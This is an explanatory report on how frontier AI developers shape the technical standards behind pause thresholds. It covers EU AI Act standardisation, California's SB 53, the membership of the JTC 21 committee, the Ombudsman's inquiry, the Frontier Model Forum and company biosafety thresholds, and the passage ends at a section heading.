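# How AI developers influence the technical standards that would define pause thresholds

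## What a pause threshold is and which standards it would rest on

A pause threshold is a stated condition that, once met, requires one or all developers of artificial intelligence to halt training or deployment. Training is the computation that produces a model, and deployment is the use of that model by customers or the company's own staff. These proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. The purpose of a threshold is to settle in advance how much danger is too much, so that the decision is not left to a company that has a finished product and a rival about to release one.

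Before anyone can follow a rule to halt when a model becomes too dangerous, someone has to specify what counts as dangerous, how to measure it and which result is too high. These specifications usually take the form of a technical standard, a document that describes a measurement or procedure precisely enough for different people to carry it out in the same way. In AI, frontier developers supply members, drafts and test data to the committees and associations that write much of this text. How much their involvement matters for a halt depends on which parts of the halt rule the standard defines.

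### Five choices in a halt rule

A rule that sets a pause threshold involves five choices: what to measure, how to test it, where to set the cut-off, who judges the result, and what happens if the model reaches the cut-off. For example, a hypothetical law might require a developer to pause if its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon.

"Help" could be measured by the model's score in a written virology exam, the hours a novice saves, or the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure they would otherwise fail. These measures can give different results, since a model may do very well in the exam and still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Help also has to be measured against a baseline. Many proposals look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available from other models and sources. If the baseline includes rival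 companies' models, each new model adds only a little to the one before it, so a series of models could each stay under the limit while the total help available to a novice keeps growing.

The standard also needs a test procedure. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. One kind is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. Suppose the standard specifies a trial with 100 volunteers who have no laboratory training. Half get the internet, half get the internet plus the model, and all of them work for eight weeks on a harmless stand-in organism. The standard could still leave open whether the model's safeguards are on, which would make it refuse many questions, and whether the volunteers get an hour's coaching in how to question it or none. The effort testers make to bring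 out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training, is called elicitation, and a test with little of it can give a low reading for a dangerous model.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the cut-off. Suppose 5 of the 50 people without the model finish the procedure, and 13 of the 50 with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 26%, which is an increase of 16 percentage points, or 2.6-fold. This model would exceed a cut-off set at a 10-point rise but not one set at a threefold rise. The result is also uncertain because there are so few volunteers, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point to about 31. With these data, development would continue if the standard required proof that the rise exceeds 10 points before a pause, but would pause if the standard required proof that the rise is below 10 points before continuing.

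Someone then has to judge the result, which could be the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator or a government agency. The rule also needs a consequence. The developer might have to withhold only that model or also stop training its successor, or every developer might have to stop. Finally, the rule should state what ends the halt.

A legislature can write in two sentences that the agency decides and that the developer must stop until the agency lets it resume. Details such as how the volunteers are coached or how wide a confidence interval should be are much harder to write into a statute, and they go out of date quickly. So a law can fix who judges and what follows while leaving the quantity, the procedure and the cut-off to "the applicable standard". In the invented case, an agency with full power to stop the model would have no grounds to do so if it were bound to a standard with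 a threefold cut-off.

The work doesn't have to be divided in exactly this way. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts some numbers in the statute itself (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a risk as "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars of property. Computing operations are easy to count, but the casualty figure describes a harm, and the legislature did not specify how to judge from a model's test score whether it could cause that harm.

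### Thresholds, and the documents and bodies behind them

Two kinds of threshold also differ at that step. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers an obligation. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, that somebody has declared unacceptable. Converting one into the other requires numbers that no model test supplies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten people a year attempt an attack, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without a model and 1 in 1,000 with one, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The model then raises expected deaths from 100 a year to 1,000. An uplift trial gives indirect evidence about the chance of success but none about how many people will try. If one person tries each year rather than ten, the whole estimate falls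 by a factor of ten. A capability threshold avoids this arithmetic, but it leaves unstated how much harm the people who set it were prepared to accept.

So far, capability thresholds have usually appeared in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers name their thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. A halt rule could combine the two, with a threshold starting the halt and an accepted safety case ending it. However, some advocates of slowing AI down reject safety cases as a basis for halts at present.

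Standards come from standards bodies and industry forums. A standards body has formal procedures for agreeing standards, with rules on who may vote, public comment and appeals. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is the best known, and CEN and CENELEC do this work for Europe. An industry forum is an association of companies that publishes shared practices without those procedures. The main one in this field is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

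Complaints about company power in standards bodies often conflate three claims that need different evidence: dominance, influence and capture. Industry dominance means that the regulated companies hold most of the seats or supply most of the drafts or data, whatever the effect on the result. It can be checked by counting, for instance from a membership list. Companies have influence when their part in writing a standard changes its text. Researchers have to infer this from drafts, votes, interviews or comparisons, because nobody can observe the standard that would have emerged otherwise. Companies can have influence without dominance. One engineer can redirect a test if nobody else in the room has ever run it, and may well improve it. Capture, the most serious charge, is a lasting shift in a rule's content or use towards the regulated companies' interest and away from the public's. A committee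 with 70% company members that adopts a strict test is dominated but not captured. To establish capture, a critic must show that the shift happened and defend a view of where the public's interest lay.

### How private text gains legal force

A standard written by a committee binds nobody by itself. Three legal devices can change that, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to give detail to a law's requirements. Committees of the European standardisation organisations draft the text, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act's *Article 40*, a general-purpose model that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers until someone shows otherwise, a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. As the Carnegie Endowment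 (2024) explains, the standards are not mandatory. A developer may show compliance in another way, but it then has to make the case without the presumption.

One of those obligations, in Article 55 of the act, requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A harmonised standard could therefore fix the test procedure, but it would not by itself create a pause threshold, because no clause in the act automatically stops a model that gets a given result. Article 40 directs those who help draft standards to promote investment and innovation and to ensure a balanced representation of interests. If the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself instead of relying on their private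 committees. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page.

The corresponding device in the United States is incorporation by reference. A federal agency names a published standard in a regulation, by title and edition, and with the approval of the Director of the Federal Register the standard's requirements become part of the regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. Incorporation by reference is stronger than the European device because a company that departs from an incorporated standard breaks the law. However, only the named edition is binding, so a revision has no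 legal force until the agency amends its rule. There is little federal regulation of frontier AI that could incorporate a standard, because federal legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

California's SB 53 works by disclosure. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters. These include "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to find out whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets its own thresholds and has no duty to adopt any standard.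 According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill likewise prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The California law requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises to halt training at some level of capability, that promise is therefore legally binding in California, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for a breach. Industry-forum practice gains legal weight once a developer copies it into its framework, but the developer can also remove it later. The developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so it can make the change before publishing it. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

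CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records an earlier, stricter version of the bill that would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had kept to their protocols. The final version included neither requirement. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Even under that proposal, the standards could draw on what companies had written, by identifying best practices "emerging from industry commitments".

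SB 53 does, however, settle one point that a standard might otherwise have decided in the developers' favour. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This exclusion lets a developer discount what a novice could find in a library, but not what a competitor's chatbot would reveal. The law therefore reduces the baseline problem in the invented example, where each model in a series adds a little.

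### Where halts stand in December 2026

No public body has a legal power designed to order an industry-wide pause. The closest is Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. They apply to one provider at a time and only within the European market, so a company could continue training a model elsewhere. California's SB 53 lets the state penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, but it doesn't let the state block a model.

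On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding, and it sets no level of danger at which anyone must stop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of safety failures. Britain has taken a similar approach. In October, its government testing body, the AI Security Institute, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier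 AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards.

The fullest recent proposal for a legal power to halt comes from a developer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation:

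1. Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a commercial release, and also internal training or deployment, where the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined administrative process.
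3. Evaluators embedded in each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen, before a model "with significantly greater capabilities" may help to improve later ones.
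5. Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei still opposes a general pause. In the same essay he calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since a single defector could put the public at risk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants federal law to be primarily a floor that states may exceed, and says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm. Courts could then find a company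 careless even if it had followed every standard.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period and moved the training of its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which means no threshold did either. The company made the decision at its own discretion, and a pause threshold is meant to replace decisions of that kind.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. One public-affairs scholar whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the incoming Democratic Congress passes. Other critics find the plan too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible while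 governments negotiate an international slowdown. In the group's model, setting the waiting period at 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. The estimate assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which the group itself considers generous.

Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so the size of the delay depends on a cut-off that nobody has written. The power to block models also lacks a written cut-off. Under his principles, an agency or testers it licenses would judge the risk, and a model that failed could be barred from release or further training. The principles name the fields to test but give no unit, procedure or number for "unacceptable risk". Lifland supports giving the government this power but still expects contested judgement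 calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid them.

An agency in that position would look for an existing standard, and frontier developers are already working on candidates. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Two weeks before they signed it, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

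## Who writes AI standards: membership counts and interviews

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning has no track record yet, so most evidence about who writes AI standards comes from older committees. The best documented is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write Europe's AI standards. A campaign group has counted its members, researchers have interviewed some of them, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has spent fourteen months on one about how the Commission oversees the committee.

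The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in fields such as critical infrastructure, education, the workplace and the courts, not for a pause threshold. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a slide presentation on the committee's work, lists its main projects as a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. None of these tests whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. The committee is therefore indirect evidence about pause thresholds, showing how companies take part when a European committee turns an AI law into technical text. The same organisations could later be asked for standards on general-purpose models. The committee's members also have to decide how much risk to allow, as would anyone writing a pause threshold. Article 9 of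 the AI Act says that the risk remaining in a high-risk system must be "acceptable" but gives no figure.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the secretariat for one and got no answer, so it compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference pages and similar sources. This produced 143 names. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, sorts them by employer:

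| Group | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's main finding was that companies and consultancies together held 55% of the places. That majority depends on counting consultants as industry, since companies alone fall well short of half. There is a case for counting them, because consultants in JTC 21 need not say publicly who pays them, and insiders told the group that large corporations hire them to speak in the national bodies of countries where they have no office. But the group could not show which of the 24 consultants were doing this, and a consultant may just as well be there to learn the rules before selling advice about them.

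Few of the European committee's 143 members worked for companies that train frontier models. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms, including Philips and the testing company DEKRA, and nearly a quarter came from American ones. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees of Microsoft, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, for a total of at least seven, or about 5% of the list. IBM and Huawei had four each. Its report mentions nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The count is fairly good evidence that industry dominates the committee, but a pause would not stop most of the companies involved.

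The list is also incomplete. The Commission, which can see the register, put the membership at more than 200. If the true number was 200, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57 people. The industry share would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did. The group saw "no reason to assume a bias" in who reports their membership online, and several insiders thought the list looked accurate. Still, a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on LinkedIn, which would push the measured share up.

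National standards bodies vote on the drafts, not the individual members of JTC 21, and each body first agrees its position in a "mirror committee" at home. A few of these committees publish their membership lists. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, 2 of 89 came from civil society. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives the corporate share as 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. These figures support the claim of corporate dominance better than the headline number does, because they come from published lists rather than LinkedIn profiles and concern the bodies that vote. However, they cover only three of the more than 20 countries that take part.

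### The Commission's two answers

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than in other safety fields. The Commission had no official figures.

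Thirteen months later, the European Commission gave a different account, telling the Ombudsman in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025, which asked, among other things, whose interests they represented. The Commission did not say how many people had answered, and outsiders cannot check the results because they are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

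The two majorities may not contradict each other, because a freelance consultant could reasonably tick "independents" on the form. If all 24 consultants on the campaigners' list had done so, the share outside industry would have been 62% instead of 45%, with the same people. Membership may also have changed in the meantime, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to return the form. A register of employers and clients would resolve most of this uncertainty, but according to the European Commission, the platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert.

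CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the committee by saying it has drawn the widest participation "ever engaged in European AI standardization", with small firms, academics and non-governmental organisations alongside large companies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has led the inclusiveness group since it began in 2023. Both are among four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, that EU law entitles to take part and the EU helps to fund, but none of the four can vote on the standards.

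### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and secure a better balance of interests. The legal argument relied on a 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

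European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened the inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which put 13 questions to the Commission. One concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible" for what the standards organisations produce or how, which she found hard to reconcile with the case law. She also asked to inspect a list of members and their employers.

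The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal publishes its reference. Drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect before then, and the Commission said it had to refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under that rule, no company that provides AI systems could sit on JTC 21, and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

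The Commission supervised the work through seven officials registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. They used a checklist to assess whether a standard leaves "room for arbitrary choices" and whether its tests are reproducible. A standard that required developers to pause at "substantial" uplift, with no procedure for measuring it, should fail such a review.

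A precise but lenient standard might pass the European Commission's review. The Commission says it checks that a standard was properly made and meets the law's requirements, but has no power to interfere further with the technical content. Suppose a law required a pause at "unacceptable" risk and a committee chose a threefold rise in novices' success as the cut-off. Officials could reject that figure by showing that it conflicted with the law, but if the law was compatible with both a twofold and a threefold rise, the committee's choice would be hard to overturn. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a published standard, but they too would have to argue that it falls short of the law.

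By the spring Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was satisfied on several points but not on secrecy. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could require of the standards organisations.

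The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get more transparency from those organisations, and suggested ways to do so.

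The decision clears the Commission of neglecting its duties and gives some support to the view that officials would notice a standard that defeated the law's purpose. But maladministration concerns how an EU institution behaved, so the decision does not settle whether companies dominate the committee. The summary contains no membership figures.

### Six late drafts

While the inquiry was running, CEN and CENELEC changed how the standards get written. The Commission had set a deadline of April 2025, later moved to August 2026, and the drafts were well behind. In October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before public consultation, known as the enquiry.

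The boards also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry. If the committee skips the vote, CEN-CENELEC say, comments from the enquiry go into the next version of the standard, and work on that version starts straight after publication. CEN-CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. They say they consulted the four stakeholder organisations beforehand and that the enquiry stays open to everyone.

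Objectors can therefore still speak, but too late to change the first edition if the national bodies approve it. If a standard defined a pause threshold, its first edition could govern several generations of models before the second appeared. The measures also make the membership count less informative. Because a few people finish the drafts, who they are matters more than how 200 experts divide between industry and everyone else, and "already-active" experts are likely to be those whose employers pay for their time.

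### The Frontier Model Forum and the wider circle

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. To join, a firm must prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, show a commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The first condition keeps out universities, safety charities and government agencies, however much they know about testing models.

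The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues. Its *Our mission* page says that member fees fund it and that its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under an operating board of the members' representatives. The Forum says it does not lobby. The founders originally planned an advisory board as well, which the Forum's *Our purpose* page says would draw on "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". Such a board can guide strategy, but the member companies keep control of the budget and the operating board.

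The Frontier Model Forum's work is much closer to the subject of pause thresholds than JTC 21's is. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four workstreams: biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks, another name for safety frameworks. One of the Forum's three mandates is to identify best practices and "support standards development". It wants a shared understanding of "threat models, evaluations, thresholds and mitigations", and has already published reports on some of these. The regulated companies hold every seat, so industry dominates the Forum by design. The Forum is open about this, and an association of developers is a natural place for engineers to compare test methods. The arrangement becomes a problem when a legislator or a court treats the Forum's output as the judgement of a balanced committee.

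At the international level, above the European committee, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Countries vote in it through their national bodies, as in Europe. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory looked at SC 42 in 2025, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and the leaders of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. People who sat on both committees told the campaigners that nearly all participants at the international level came from Big Tech. There is little data to check this against. The most recent head count the campaigners found was a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

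In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the AI consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 member organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta as well as universities and civil society groups. It advises NIST but does not vote on standards, so its membership shows who has access to the agency's staff but gives little indication of who makes the decisions.

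### What participants describe

Membership counts don't show how a company with four people on a committee of 200 might still shape the result, but interviews can. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards. Those it quotes by name include the chair and vice-chair of JTC 21 and people from trade-union, consumer and civil-liberties organisations, while several others asked for anonymity. The sample is small, the group chose it, and no company representative appears in it.

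The academic evidence is more systematic. The doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025, Institut Polytechnique de Paris) draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts and fieldwork in the committee. The experts disagreed about much, including whether industry's presence was an opportunity to make standards practical or a risk that industry would control them. There was a clearer pattern in resources, with experts from large companies tending to work in teams while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money and often ended up frustrated.

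A multinational with offices in several EU countries can pay to join the national body in each, and so help form several countries' positions. One expert with long experience told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". A former consumer representative had also seen an expert defend a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, though the head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed.

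ETUC's representative called following the work "a full-time job". The European Commission says it gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all their standards work, not just AI. It says these grants cover most of the costs, but concedes that long procedures and the expense of taking part still hold such organisations back.

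Far fewer people write the standards than appear on any membership list. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and "maximum five" write the standards. Drafting usually starts with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies at this point, and that those who already have a policy "can set the frame". The closer the standard is to a company's existing practice, the less it costs the company to comply. The advantage would probably be larger in frontier AI, because developers have published safety frameworks that include thresholds and few others have a comparable text to offer.

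Experts in JTC 21 disagreed over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as Europe's quality management standard. An expert who sat on both the ISO/IEC committee and JTC 21 described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt it. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 and was also editing the European text. Other experts objected that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The experts eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it where necessary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

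The companies did not get the text they are said to have wanted, and the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the purpose. But the companies supplied the starting point, and the other participants spent a year arguing about how far to move from it. Some interviewees suspected that the delay suited Big Tech, which they thought preferred to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct evidence of intent. The committee's secretariat has ordinary explanations for the delay, such as the novelty of the subject and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

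Part of the quarrel was about the word "risk". The Commission reads it in 42001 as risk to the organisation, and in the AI Act as risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert on both committees said that the international definition would have let firms "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody had challenged it in SC 42 until a law depended on it. A definition of this kind could affect a pause threshold more than a change in the cut-off would. If a developer could count revenue lost from a delayed release as a risk and weigh it against the deaths the release might cause, a model could stay below the limit whatever number the standard contained.

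The wording of a standard can similarly shift between "shall", which marks a requirement that a company must meet to conform, and "should", which marks a recommendation that it may ignore. A halt rule written as a recommendation would not oblige anyone to halt. The same expert said many international AI standards stayed at recommendations because technology companies lobbied, since "requirements cost industry a lot of money". Only requirements help a company earn the presumption of conformity in Europe, so JTC 21 could not simply copy those international standards.

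Insiders have access to documents that outsiders lack. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies, and the code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what without consent. One non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the files. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process, states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

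People who study American AI policy describe comparable channels. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The study covers policy in general rather than standards committees, and its figures don't measure how well each channel works. Still, it suggests that the complaints from JTC 21 are not peculiar to European procedure.

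### The text nobody can observe

Companies have committee seats, staff and early drafts, and people who took part in the meetings say companies use these to influence the text. But membership counts and interviews can't show what the text would have been without the companies' involvement.

An insider in the campaigners' report blames lobbying for weak international AI standards. Gornet argues instead that standards organisations keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values, and so recycle ethics charters. A committee of professors might do the same if asked how much discrimination is acceptable. Gornet also argues that AI standards should not try to set thresholds for ethics and fundamental rights. Either cause would lead to the same vague document, but the remedy for a pause threshold would differ. If lobbying is the cause, removing the companies from the committee should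 produce a number, but if the committee is avoiding the choice, removing them would not help and a legislature would have to set the number.

Interviewees are poorly placed to decide between these explanations. A participant who lost an argument to a Microsoft engineer may sincerely believe that the company's power decided it, while the engineer may just as sincerely believe that the better argument won. The Commission defends industry's role by saying that the committee needs the companies' technical knowledge. This is plausible, but the Commission likewise cannot show that a committee without them would have written a worse standard.

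The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to a comparison, since the international text existed before the Europeans began to change it, but companies sat on both committees. A better test would follow one clause through its drafts and identify who proposed each change and who employed them. But CEN-CENELEC keep the drafts on a platform that only participants and a limited number of Commission officials can open, and the platform does not record the experts' employers.

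## How companies' own thresholds become shared standards: comparing the texts

Frontier developers publish their safety frameworks with version numbers and dates, and the Frontier Model Forum publishes its reports, whereas JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential. Anyone can compare the frameworks with the Forum's reports to see which wording carried over from a company's policy into a shared document and what was left out.

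The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) names three founding texts: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a primer by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. By June 2025 all six Forum members had a framework, and more than a dozen companies had published one.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

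The three texts compared here differ in age. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025. Google DeepMind's wording is from version 2.0 of its framework, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduced in May 2025 alongside other members' thresholds.

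| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Help for people with a basic technical background in making and using a catastrophic weapon; a higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon | Help for novices in creating a known threat; a higher threshold covers new threats and models that work without people | Help for an actor with few resources in carrying out scientific protocols that also have harmless uses |
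| Test | No fixed test; staff weigh all the evidence | Comparison with the tools available in 2021 | No baseline in the threshold wording |
| Cut-off | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" | "Substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties |
| Judge | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI | Google |
| Consequence | Keep or improve existing safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Safeguards, which may depend on what other companies adopt |

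None of the cut-offs contains a number. In the invented trial where a model raises novices' success from 10% to 26%, any of the three companies could call the rise significant, or decline to, without departing from its own text. Anthropic explains that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. Its first policy was more specific. Testers were to use 1% of a model's computing budget on elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between the models they tested and the danger level. Anthropic replaced both figures with more general requirements in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

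The companies also set a high minimum for how severe the harm must be. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons whose consequences would match or exceed those of COVID-19. The company's policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's SB 53 uses the same word for an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

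No company listed a halt as the direct consequence of reaching its biological threshold, so a developer with working safeguards can cross the threshold and carry on. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, Anthropic recently concluded that its model Mythos 5 met the lower biological threshold but not the higher one, and it applied protective measures for both. Such measures include classifiers, which are smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and defences against theft of the model.

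### What the Forum took from the companies

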